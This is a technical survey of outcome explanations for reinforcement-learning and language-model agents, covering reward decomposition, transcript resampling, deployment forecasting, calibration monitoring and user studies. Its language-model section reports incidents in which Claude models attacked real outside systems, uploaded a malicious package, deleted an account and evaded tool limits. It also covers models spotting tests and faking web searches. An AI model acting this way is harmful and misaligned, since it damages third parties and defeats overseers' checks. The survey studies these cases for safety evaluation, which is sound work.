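The analyst can also look at the values further along the aisle. Suppose the robot discovers after two steps whether the aisle is blocked, and its value estimates at that point are 9 for a clear aisle and −3 for a blocked one. Both are correct for the current rewards. If $p$ is the chance of a blockage, then

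$$-2 + 9(1-p) - 3p = 6.40,$$

which gives $p = 0.05$. This works because there are only two possibilities and one unknown. It also assumes that the junction's Q-value has no error of its own, so it would be sensible to ask the developer how often the training aisle was blocked.

A Q-value can closely match the simulation even when the agent expected the wrong future. For example, a Q-value of 4.60 would still match if the robot had learned to expect delivery at step 3 on 52% of trips, delivery at step 8 on the rest, and no strandings.

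### Splitting the value by type of reward

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues study another built-in method in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. The agent has a separate Q-value for each type of reward and adds them up to choose an action. For the robot, the types would be delivery, stranding and time.

| | Short aisle, as trained | Short aisle, simulated | Long route |
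|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9.88 | 9.50 | 9.80 |
| Stranding | −0.25 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| Time | −3.23 | −3.90 | −4.98 |
| Total | 6.40 | 4.60 | 4.42 |

According to the trained values, the short aisle is better in every respect, including stranding. This accurately explains why the robot prefers it, but it would badly mislead an operator who took it as a forecast, because at the current site the aisle's only advantage is time.

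When there are many types of reward, Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the explanation to the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In the simulated figures, the short aisle gains 1.08 in time and loses 0.90 in delivery and stranding combined, so time alone is a sufficient reason.

The separate values have to describe the same policy. Juozapaitis and colleagues' method updates every component using the next action with the highest total value. An earlier method, HRA, computes each component as if the agent will choose whatever is best for that type of reward. In a small grid world, an HRA agent directly below a treasure kept walking into a wall. Its gold component had included gold that the agent could still have collected but never did. A built-in explanation can therefore be wrong about the agent's behaviour.

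Reward decomposition can also expose problems in training. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the agents' decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which developers add to guide learning, and hardly at all on the rewards for landing safely or crashing. In the HRA agent, some components that could only bring penalties had large positive values, which Juozapaitis and colleagues traced to the optimiser that adjusted the network's weights.

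The reward can be split into components after the agent is trained. In Kim and colleagues' system, a language model rewrites the reward function's code so that it returns each component separately, and a simulator then estimates the totals. This needs the reward code and a simulator but no retraining. For the robot, it would produce the simulated column of the table, not the trained one.

### Making the agent choose by its predictions

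Lin, Lam and Fern (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, object that explanations based on simulation have no connection to how the agent computes its preferences. The objection is fair when a simulation is used to explain why an agent chose something, but it doesn't make the simulation's forecasts any less accurate.

In their design, one network predicts the future totals of features that a person has chosen, such as fuel use or damage. A second network computes the Q-value from those predictions alone:

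$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big).$$

$\hat{Q}_F$ is the list of predictions and $\hat{C}$ is the function that combines them. To explain why the agent prefers one action to another, the program takes the difference between the two actions on each prediction and weights it. The weighted differences add up to the gap between the two Q-values, apart from small numerical error, so the explanation accounts for the whole preference.

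This requires suitable features and training from scratch. Lin and colleagues' agents performed about as well as standard ones or better in three test environments. The researchers used simulation to check the predictions, and the errors were small by the end of training.

An explanation can fully account for an agent's preference even when the agent's predictions are wrong. In a strategy game with two lanes, one agent faced an opponent it hadn't trained against. It had enough money to defend the bottom lane but spent little there and lost to an attack on that lane. The explanation showed that it valued the damage it expected to do later in the top lane more than defending the bottom one. Lin and colleagues think this is probably because its training opponent had never beaten it with such an attack. A simulation against the new opponent could have predicted the loss, but it wouldn't have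 shown that the agent was relying on doing damage later in the top lane.

### Adding a reward timetable to a trained agent

Temporal reward decomposition, the method that Towers and colleagues illustrate with the drone, replaces each Q-value with a list of the next $N$ expected rewards and a remainder. After each transition, the first entry moves towards the reward just received. Each later entry moves towards the discounted entry one place earlier in the next state's list. In Space Invaders, the list showed rewards arriving every 8 or 9 steps. In Seaquest, waiting instead of firing only delayed a reward, after which the lists for the two actions converged again.

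To get such a list for an existing agent, Towers and colleagues train a new network, the student. The student first learns from a million of the original agent's stored transitions while imitating that agent's choices, then plays for another four million steps. This took about seven hours on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, and training ran about 10% slower than for a standard agent.

That is easy for an Atari game, but it could be hard for a robot without a simulator. The student is also a new agent. In the runs for which Towers and colleagues report final scores, it beat the original by 3% in Breakout, 9% in Space Invaders and 13% in Ms. Pac-Man, which suggests that it played somewhat differently. The student would need its own safety tests if the owner deployed it, and if the owner keeps the original instead, the list describes a different network's expectations. Ruggeri and colleagues'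 Temporal Policy Decomposition avoids retraining the agent, but it forecasts what the agent will do rather than showing what the agent expected.

The owner can check how often the student and the original choose the same action in recorded states. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they expect the same future. For example, a robot trained with the short aisle blocked 5% of the time and one trained with it blocked 20% of the time would both take it.

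## Language-model agents: replayed transcripts and simulated deployments

A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Developers turn one into an agent by letting it call tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and adding the tools' output to the text it reads. Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act, so an analyst can read what the agent apparently expects. But this reasoning may not be what drives the agent's actions, and the analyst still needs many runs to estimate how often an outcome would follow.

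Suppose the warehouse uses such an agent as its dispatcher. The agent reads orders, can check a camera in the short aisle, and sends the robot along one of the two routes.

| Term | Meaning for a language-model agent | Example for the dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| State | The transcript, plus the condition of files and services | The orders and messages so far, and where the forklifts are |
| Action | A message or a tool call | Checking the camera |
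| Transition | The action and what comes back, such as a tool's reply | The camera request and the picture |
| Policy | The model with its instructions and settings | The same |
| Log | A store of transcripts | Last month's dispatches |

The policy is usually random, so the same model can continue the same transcript in different ways.

### Resampling a recorded run

The procedure is close to the one for a simulated robot:

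1. Stop a recorded run at the point in question, such as just before the dispatcher sends the robot.
2. Restore the files and services, and the text the model could read at that point. In long runs, the software may have replaced earlier text with a summary, in which case the model should get the summary.
3. Let the unchanged model continue many times, with the same instructions and settings.
4. Sort the endings into outcomes. Analysts often use another model for this, because an agent can do the same thing in many different words.
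5. Report how often each outcome occurred and how many steps the continuations covered.

If the dispatcher sends the robot without checking the camera in 30 of 200 continuations, the estimate is 15%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 11% to 21%. The estimate applies only to that stopping point.

A single transcript can be very misleading. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI company Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security exercises. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In one case, an unreleased research model attacked several outside systems, then recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point and let it continue for up to ten actions, the model stopped in only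 5.5% of continuations. The original transcript alone could have led a reader to conclude wrongly that this model stops when it realises a target is real.

Here too, the chance that the model stops depends on the horizon. If each further block of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would stop within 100 actions 43% of the time and within 500 actions 94% of the time. If the blocks are strongly correlated, a run that doesn't stop early might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which case is closer to the truth.

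The analyst can also edit the transcript before resampling, which makes the foil a different situation instead of a different action. Anthropic did this with a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the exercise's fictional target. The model made some contact with the company's system in 69% of continuations from the unedited transcript. Adding a record showing that the business had existed for years only reduced this to 67%. A banner saying that access wasn't permitted reduced it to 23%, and a stronger note from the operator reduced it to zero. The model's behavior apparently depended on whether it had permission, not on whether the company was real.

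Editing a transcript can also show whether an agent's stated reason affects what it does. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository while repeatedly writing that its environment was simulated. Adding stronger evidence that the internet was real, at the point where the model was about to commit to this plan, raised the share of continuations in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time. Only an unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route. Anthropic had earlier said that the models attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation, and now says it shouldn't have made such a strong claim based on the models' own statements.

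Asking the agent directly is no more reliable. When Anthropic interrupted the Mythos 5 run to ask about real-world harm, the model acknowledged it in 13% of answers, but in 27% when the question was described as a private note.

Resampling from a late point can show whether the outcome was already settled by then. *Divergent Paths* (2026) does this for AgentClinic, a test in which an agent gathers evidence about a patient and makes a diagnosis. For each agent, it resampled only the final diagnosis, ten times for each of 200 runs from 20 cases. The evidence gathered mostly settled whether the diagnosis was correct, but for weaker agents, a correct and an incorrect diagnosis were about equally likely in a substantial minority of runs. In those runs, the evidence alone can't explain why the agent got the diagnosis right or wrong. Even ten matching diagnoses don't prove that the outcome was settled,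 since ten samples can easily miss a less likely diagnosis.

### Forecasting a new model from old conversations

Results from one stopping point may not apply to another. Anthropic had the newer Claude Opus 5 continue the incident transcripts from just before the harmful actions. Opus 5 declined to go ahead every time in the Mythos 5 transcript but almost never in the research model's transcript. To forecast how a new model will behave in general use, the analyst needs a representative set of situations.

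In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI sample user messages from past conversations with an existing model, delete everything after each one, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. The log is off-policy because a different model wrote the earlier replies in each conversation.

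The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. Across three of these releases, the forecast and actual rates of misbehaviour had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This makes the forecasts look more accurate than they are, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others, and any method that gets the rough order right will have a high correlation.

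Beating the assumption that nothing will change is a harder test for the forecasts. Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the results. The forecasts did better than the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, but not on average. They did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method therefore seems most useful when behaviour has changed a lot, but nobody knows in advance whether it has.

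The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue conversations from its own period of use. Any difference between the rates in these replays and the real rates had to come mainly from the replay software and tools, which turned out to cause most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Anyone who replays transcripts can use the same check to estimate how much error their replay setup adds.

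The same graders also produce both the forecast and actual rates, so the two can agree even if the graders are wrong. GPT-5.4's recorded rate for disallowed self-harm content was 3.7 per 100,000. If a grader falsely flagged one reply in 50,000, those false flags would account for more than half of that rate.

### When another model plays the tools or the user

The environment is harder to copy when an agent makes hundreds of tool calls. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a replay that gives a new model the recorded tool outputs. These outputs are real, but they exist only for the calls made in the original run. If the dispatcher checked the camera in that run but asks for the forklift schedule in the replay, there is no recorded output to return. Giving it the camera picture anyway would show how it interprets the same evidence, but not what would have happened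 after it asked for the schedule.

The analyst can instead have a second model write the tool's replies. The $p$ terms in the probability of a run then come from that model, so its tendencies affect the result. If its replies nearly always describe a clear aisle, the dispatcher will look safer than it is. Tool failures are especially important to reproduce, because Williams and colleagues note that unexpected ones often lead to misbehaviour.

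They tested model-played tools on about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. The model playing the tools had four aids:

- the original run, including its tool replies;
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which the model could execute commands;
- a database of tool calls and replies from other runs;
- read-only access to network services.

A judge model then had to pick the real continuation from a pair in which the other was simulated. It picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all four, which is close to chance. But GPT-5.4 both acted as the judge and simulated the tools, and the researchers had tuned the tool simulator's instructions against this judge, so a different judge might notice more. More reassuringly, when GPT-5.4 continued its own runs with these simulated tools, it misbehaved at rates similar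 to the real ones.

The original run is a less useful guide when the new agent acts very differently from the one that produced it. This coverage problem also affects the 5.5% figure for Anthropic's research model, because a Claude model simulated the tools in those continuations.

A model can also play the user, but it may be more patient or give clearer instructions than a real person. Williams and colleagues avoid the problem by generating only one reply, so they don't simulate how users would react to it. In early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their forecasts. For a long-running agent, the analyst can try several different models as the user and see whether the frequencies change.

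### Behaviour too rare to sample

A behaviour that never appears in a few hundred continuations may still occur when a model answers billions of queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it produces the behaviour. When the behaviour is a specific wording, they calculate this from the probabilities the model assigns to each token, so the wording doesn't have to appear in a sample.

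Let $Q(n)$ be the probability that only one query in $n$ reaches or exceeds. For large $n$, they assume that

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

and estimate the constants $C$ and $k$ from the ten riskiest queries in the test set. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000. In powers of ten, the exponent has gone from −6 to −4, so it shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries. For 100,000 queries it would be about −1.8, which is a probability of 1.7%.

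They tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, using Claude models that are now outdated. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast how risky the riskiest query would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest ten, was too low 72% of the time.

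The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the test queries, and they depend on just ten data points. Forecasting is harder for agents because a harmful outcome may take many tool calls, and its probability then depends on the tools' replies. Probabilities read from the model cover only the agent's actions, not those replies. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) estimates a query's probability another way, by sampling in the model's internal activations, and suggests using the results in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. An analyst who can only query the model couldn't use this method.

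### Agents that recognise a test

A language model may recognise a test and behave differently, so the frequencies measured in the test would be wrong for real use. Williams and colleagues asked separate copies of GPT-5.2, now an older model, to sort transcripts into tests and real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of the real conversations. The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions.

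A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. GPT-5.2's reasoning explicitly mentioned being tested in 1.2% and 26.8% of samples in two groups of tests for misbehaviour, compared with 0.018% in real conversations. Rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the real rates on every measure, so using real usage logs seems to reduce this problem substantially.

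Models can also mistake a real situation for a simulated one, as Anthropic's models did when they dismissed evidence that they were on the real internet. This mistake can completely change what a model does. The research model stopped in every continuation when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and in none when the statement was that it was simulated. With a neutral insertion, it stopped in 14% of continuations, which is a fairer baseline than the 5.5% without any insertion.

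This makes results from artificial environments hard to interpret. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Two newer models did so in about 30%, but only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated. These results don't show how often the newer models would do the same on the real internet.

Usage logs don't cover every kind of use. To protect privacy, Williams and colleagues removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who allowed their data to be used to improve models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and, for technical reasons, conversations with attached files, so their forecasts may be wrong for those kinds of use. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a new tool. Rare failures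 are easily missed too, since one that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

Outside researchers rarely have such logs. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is good enough for a rough estimate of chat behaviour, but they didn't test whether public data would work for agents that use tools.

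### Services that can't be reset and runs that do harm

Unlike a robot stranded in a simulator, a language-model agent with live tools can do real damage while someone is studying it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of incident on real systems. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. It still cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

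Other cases were more serious. Fifteen outside machines installed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded, and one of them leaked a password or key that the model used to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 deleted a user's account at the real company it attacked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, it would take such actions in about 21 of another 100 runs.

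Continuations that act on live services can also affect each other. If one deletes an account, the next starts without it, so the runs are no longer independent samples from the same state. Something like this may have happened with Opus 4.7, which attacked the same company in four runs. It found user accounts there that Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

Read-only access prevents most changes, but a web request can still send private information to an outside service. It is safest to disconnect the agent from live services and check from outside that it is isolated, because the instructions given to Anthropic's models were wrong about their isolation. For the dispatcher, the analyst would connect the robot simulator to the command that sends out the robot, and replace the live camera with recorded pictures of clear and blocked aisles.

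## Testing an explanation: accuracy and usefulness to people

An outcome explanation can make wrong forecasts, or it can make correct ones and still leave people with a mistaken idea of what the agent will do. Testing its accuracy requires outcomes to compare the forecasts with, and testing its usefulness requires an experiment with people.

### Checking forecasts against held-out runs

The analyst should compare the explanation with held-out runs, which were not used to produce it. If 50 of 1,000 runs ended in a stranding, an estimate of 5% will fit those 1,000 runs perfectly, whatever the true risk. New runs from the same simulator can reveal that the analyst used too few runs, but the analyst needs real trips to find out whether the simulator is wrong. With a log, holding out the most recent weeks is usually best, because a random sample of trips would come from the same period as the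 rest and could hide a recent change.

A single trip can't confirm or refute a forecast of 5%, so the analyst has to look at many forecasts together. Forecasts are calibrated if events happen as often as predicted. For example, about 5% of the trips with a forecast risk of 5% should end in a stranding.

*EGT* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) samples predicted runs from a neural network to estimate the probability that an off-road robot will complete a planned path. Of the paths that looked certain to succeed, 99.2% did. The least promising paths had an average predicted chance of success of 6.6%, but 21.3% of them succeeded. Underestimating success is a cautious error, but underestimating the risk of failure by as much could be dangerous.

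The overall accuracy doesn't reveal this problem. The method correctly classified 97.4% of 650 simulated trials on unfamiliar terrain as passable or impassable. But the reported error rates imply that only about 50 of the paths were impassable, so calling every path passable would have been right about 92% of the time.

A forecast can be calibrated overall and still be wrong under particular conditions. Suppose the robot's 5% risk is an average of 2% with light parcels and 14% with heavy ones, which make up a quarter of its trips. A forecast of 5% for every trip is calibrated overall but far too low for heavy parcels. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) warns that errors under different conditions can cancel out in this way. The analyst should check calibration separately for each condition that matters to the operator.

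The Brier score gives credit for such distinctions. It is the average squared difference between the forecast $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2.$$

Lower scores are better. On average, the single 5% forecast would score 0.0475 and the separate forecasts 0.0448. The difference is small because strandings are rare, so detecting it takes many trips.

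An explanation can also omit an outcome. If the robot starts scraping the shelves, an explanation that covers only deliveries and strandings will still pass every numerical check. To catch such omissions, Williams and colleagues search a language model's real conversations after its release for kinds of misbehaviour that weren't on their list. They also check whether each known kind became more or less common, as forecast. Among the kinds whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was correct 84% of the time.

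### Monitoring after deployment

Suppose the explanation gives a 5% risk of stranding in the short aisle, and the robot then makes 400 trips through it. The expected number of strandings is 20, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{400 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 4.4.$$

About 12 to 28 strandings would be unremarkable, but 34 would be 3.2 standard deviations above the expected number. If the true risk were 5%, a count that high or higher would happen only about 0.2% of the time, so the operator should conclude that the explanation no longer holds.

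The risk estimated from the new records is 8.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 6.1% to 11.6%. At that risk, the short aisle's expected return would fall from 4.60 to at most 3.6. If the long route hasn't changed, its return of 4.42 is now clearly better.

This calculation treats the original 5% as exact. If the estimate came from 1,000 simulated runs, its sampling error would raise the standard deviation to about 5.2, and 34 strandings would still be surprising. With only 100 simulated runs, the standard deviation would be about 9.7, and 34 strandings would be consistent with the explanation, but only because the explanation was imprecise.

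The 0.2% figure also assumes that the operator decided in advance to check after 400 trips. Someone who checks every day has many chances to see a suspicious count by luck. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, propose monitoring forecasts with e-values, a measure of evidence that remains valid however often someone checks.

A simple e-value for the robot compares the 5% forecast with a rival forecast of 10%. It starts at 1. After each trip, the operator multiplies it by the probability of the result under the rival forecast, divided by its probability under the original one. A stranding multiplies the e-value by $0.10/0.05 = 2$, and a trip without one multiplies it by $0.90/0.95 \approx 0.947$. If the 5% forecast is right, the average multiplier is exactly 1, and the chance that the e-value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. After 34 strandings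 in 400 trips, it is

$$2^{34} \times \left(\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)^{366} \approx 44.$$

Dividing 1 by the e-value gives a cautious p-value, here about 2.3%. This is weaker evidence than the 0.2% from the single check because the e-value method lets the operator look at the results at any time. If the risk had doubled to 10%, the e-value would typically reach 20 after about 150 trips. To detect a fall in the risk, the operator would need another e-value with a lower rival forecast.

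Plotting the e-value over time can help find the cause. If it starts to climb in the week when the warehouse resurfaced its floor, the new floor is a likely cause. A falling e-value is harder to interpret because, according to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts*, it may mean either that the forecasts are accurate again or that they are now wrong in a different way.

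The operator should count each stranding only once. If the software makes a new eight-step forecast at every step, several forecasts will cover the same stranding, and treating them as independent would exaggerate the evidence. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) handles forecasts several steps ahead separately because of this overlap. For the robot, the easiest solution is to use one forecast per trip.

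Monitoring is worthwhile even if nobody has changed the agent. Williams and colleagues found that a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. However, monitoring tests only the action the agent takes, so it can't check the 2% forecast for the long route if the robot never goes that way.

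A forecast can also become outdated during a trip. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023), a robot simulates its task before starting and stores the range of states it predicts for each step. If it observes a sufficiently surprising state, it runs new simulations and updates its forecast. For the warehouse robot, meeting a blockage raises the risk of stranding from 5% to 25%. The original forecast already allowed for blockages, so it wasn't wrong, but the operator now needs the new one. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) applies this kind of assessment to deciding how much autonomy a robot should have during a task.

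### Identifying an agent's goal

An accurate forecast is of little use if people misunderstand it. In the Ms. Pac-Man study by Towers and colleagues, 100 participants had to identify an agent's goal from four options: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. Each participant answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, from 1 to 5 |
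|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar recorded moment | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Predicted rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. The study had no group without explanations, but this matters less than usual because Towers and colleagues paired every game screen with explanations from all four agents, so the screen alone gave no clue to the right answer.

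The two explanations that describe the future did best, but predicted rewards did well largely because of one goal. Participants who saw them were right 50.5% of the time when the agent was trying to lose a life, but only about 30% of the time on average for the other three goals. That agent was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs. The predicted rewards did little to help them tell, say, a dot-eating agent from one that was trying to survive.

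The videos also worked better for some goals than others. Accuracy was 69.3% for the agent that ate pills and ghosts but 40.5% for the one that ate dots, which people often mistook for the pill-and-ghost agent. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal.

People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. It was somewhat informative for the videos, where "unconfident" answers were right 31% of the time and "very confident" ones 60%. But for descriptions of the next action, "very confident" answers were right only 21% of the time. People also rated their understanding of these descriptions almost as highly as their understanding of the videos. They gave their lowest rating to predicted rewards, which had the second-highest accuracy.

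### What people prefer

Van der Waa and colleagues surveyed 82 people about explanations of their grid-world agent. Participants saw the explanations in pairs and picked the one from each pair that better helped them understand the agent. They tended to prefer explanations that covered the whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey measured preference rather than understanding, because it did not test whether the preferred explanations led to better predictions. The grid world was also so simple that an explanation of a single action may have seemed trivial.

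The user studies of COViz, the program that shows a car's actual future beside an alternative one, illustrate how far preference and accuracy can diverge. Amitai and colleagues asked people which of two things an agent cared about more, such as driving fast or changing lanes. Their first study had 115 participants after exclusions, and each saw one kind of explanation:

- Clips of the agent with no further explanation: 31% correct.
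- COViz: 42%.
- Bar charts of the agent's Q-values, split by type of reward: 45%.
- COViz and the bar charts together: 64%.

In the second study, 49 people tried all the explanations except the plain clips. They again did best with the combination, with 63% correct, compared with 48% for the bar charts and 40% for COViz. Yet 57% ranked COViz first and 53% ranked the combination last. Some found the combination confusing. In the first study, people who saw only the plain clips were the most satisfied, although the differences weren't statistically significant.

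These scores are hard to compare with guessing. Amitai and colleagues describe COViz and the bar charts as better than random, but guessing between two options should give 50%. The combination's advantage over the other groups doesn't depend on the comparison with guessing. But the bar charts came from built-in reward decomposition, which an ordinary agent lacks.

An explanation can also make people more confident but hardly more accurate. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict how GPT-4, now an old language model, would answer yes-or-no questions. Participants made one prediction after seeing the model's answer to a related question, and another after also seeing its explanation of that answer. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct answers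 in 700. Some of that gain may have come from seeing the question twice. These explanations were the model's own accounts of its reasoning, not forecasts of outcomes, but any explanation could make an operator more confident without making them more accurate.

### Predicting what agents will do

In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2026) tested explanations of teams in which each agent follows its own policy. Their software analyses many runs to work out which agents do which tasks and which tasks must come first, and it marks cases where the order is uncertain.

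In one study, 20 people used either these summaries or a separate flowchart for each agent. On average, they answered 4.25 of 6 questions correctly with the summaries and 3.1 with the flowcharts. Although they learned their scores before rating the explanations, they rated the two kinds about equally on six of seven scales.

In a separate study, 21 people used explanations to predict what a team of search-and-rescue robots would do. The explanations covered when the robots do a task, why they don't do it under certain conditions, and what they do next. Participants did much better with these explanations than with ones from an older method. Across the three kinds of question, the average improvement ranged from 2.2 to 3.0 times the standard deviation of the individual improvements.

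These effects are very large, but the older method was designed for single agents, and Boggess and colleagues had to adapt it. Neither study had a group without explanations, so the results don't show how much better people predicted with explanations than they would have by just watching the robots.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) tested graphs of cause and effect in a simple strategy game. An arrow might show that building more ranged units tends to reduce the opponent's heavy units. Eight experienced players predicted what would happen a few steps later, both with the graph and without it. Without it, they had SHAP values and could look back at earlier moments in the game. Each player answered different questions in the two conditions. They got 8 out of 8 right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it.

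This evidence is encouraging but weak, and Zhang and colleagues call the study exploratory. If each player answered one question with each aid, four of them were right only with the graph. A split that one-sided would happen one time in eight even if the two aids were equally good.

### Designing a better test

The most informative test gives people new cases and asks them to predict what will happen. For the warehouse robot, it could work like this:

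1. Choose situations with different loads, battery levels and aisle conditions, and use held-out runs to find out how often each outcome occurs.
2. Randomly divide the operators into three groups. One gets no explanation, one gets only the two expected returns, and one gets the full outcome table.
3. Ask each operator which route they would choose and how many of 100 trips they expect to end in a stranding.
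4. Score the answers against the held-out runs.

The cases need to be new because an operator who reads "5%" and then answers "5%" about the same situation has only repeated what they read. In some cases, the robot's choice should also be a bad one, because otherwise an operator who always agrees with the robot would score well.

The group without an explanation shows how much people can work out for themselves. Singh and colleagues' coffee-making study included such a group, so it is feasible. The group with only the expected returns shows whether the full table is worth the extra reading. The study would need about 170 answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct route choices from 50% to 65%. It would need more if each operator gave several answers, because one person's answers tend to be alike.

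The analyst can also ask operators how likely each of their answers is to be correct, then check whether those estimates are calibrated. About 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence should be correct. Satisfaction ratings are useful for finding confusing wording, or an explanation so unpleasant that nobody will read it, but they can't replace this test.

### What games and crowdworkers leave untested

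Many participants in these studies were online workers or people recruited through university mailing lists, who briefly studied a game or simulation they had no responsibility for. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, the median participant spent about 14 minutes on the whole survey. A warehouse operator may work with the same robot for months. Short studies can't test whether that experience would help the operator spot an implausible forecast, or whether the operator would stop reading the explanations once they became routine.

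Studies with doctors come closer to real work. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed two drugs for each of 16 patient cases. Advice from an AI system strongly influenced the doses they chose, but adding a simple feature-importance explanation had no further effect. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were didn't match whether the explanations influenced their prescriptions.

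In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) recorded where 19 intensive-care doctors looked while treating a mannequin in a hospital simulation suite. The researchers invented the AI advice and made some of it dangerous. With each recommendation, the doctors saw four explanations at once, including the predicted effect on mortality. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes this effect as the AI's predicted change in short-term mortality after a change in dose, so it is an outcome explanation.

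The doctors looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations compared with 704 when it was safe. Nagendran and colleagues attribute almost all of the increase to the recommendation itself. They found no clear increase in attention to the explanations, though the study was too small to rule one out. The doctors' ratings of the explanations were again unrelated to how much they looked at them.

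All four explanations appeared together, so the study can't show whether the mortality forecast alone would have helped doctors reject dangerous advice. None of these studies tested whether people given only a forecast, such as "5% risk of stranding", made better decisions over weeks of real work.

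## Choosing between outcome explanations and an interpretable agent

An outcome explanation leaves the agent unchanged. The alternative is to use an interpretable agent, such as a small decision tree or a short program. The owner can then check and edit the rule behind every decision, but still needs simulation or data to find out what those decisions lead to.

### What a readable policy offers

Suppose the developer of the warehouse robot replaces its neural network with this decision tree:

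- At the junction:
  - if the parcel weighs more than 20 kg, take the long route;
  - otherwise, take the short aisle.
- Anywhere else:
  - if the way ahead is blocked, try to get past;
  - otherwise, go forward.

The four actions at the ends of the branches are called leaves. An operator can see that the battery level never affects the route. The operator can send more parcels the long way by changing 20 to 15, without retraining anything. The operator can also easily prove that the robot never chooses the short aisle when its scale reads 25 kg, because only one leaf leads into that aisle and a 25 kg reading never reaches that leaf. With a network, 1,000 simulated trips might miss the one combination of weight, battery level and position that sends a heavy parcel the wrong way.

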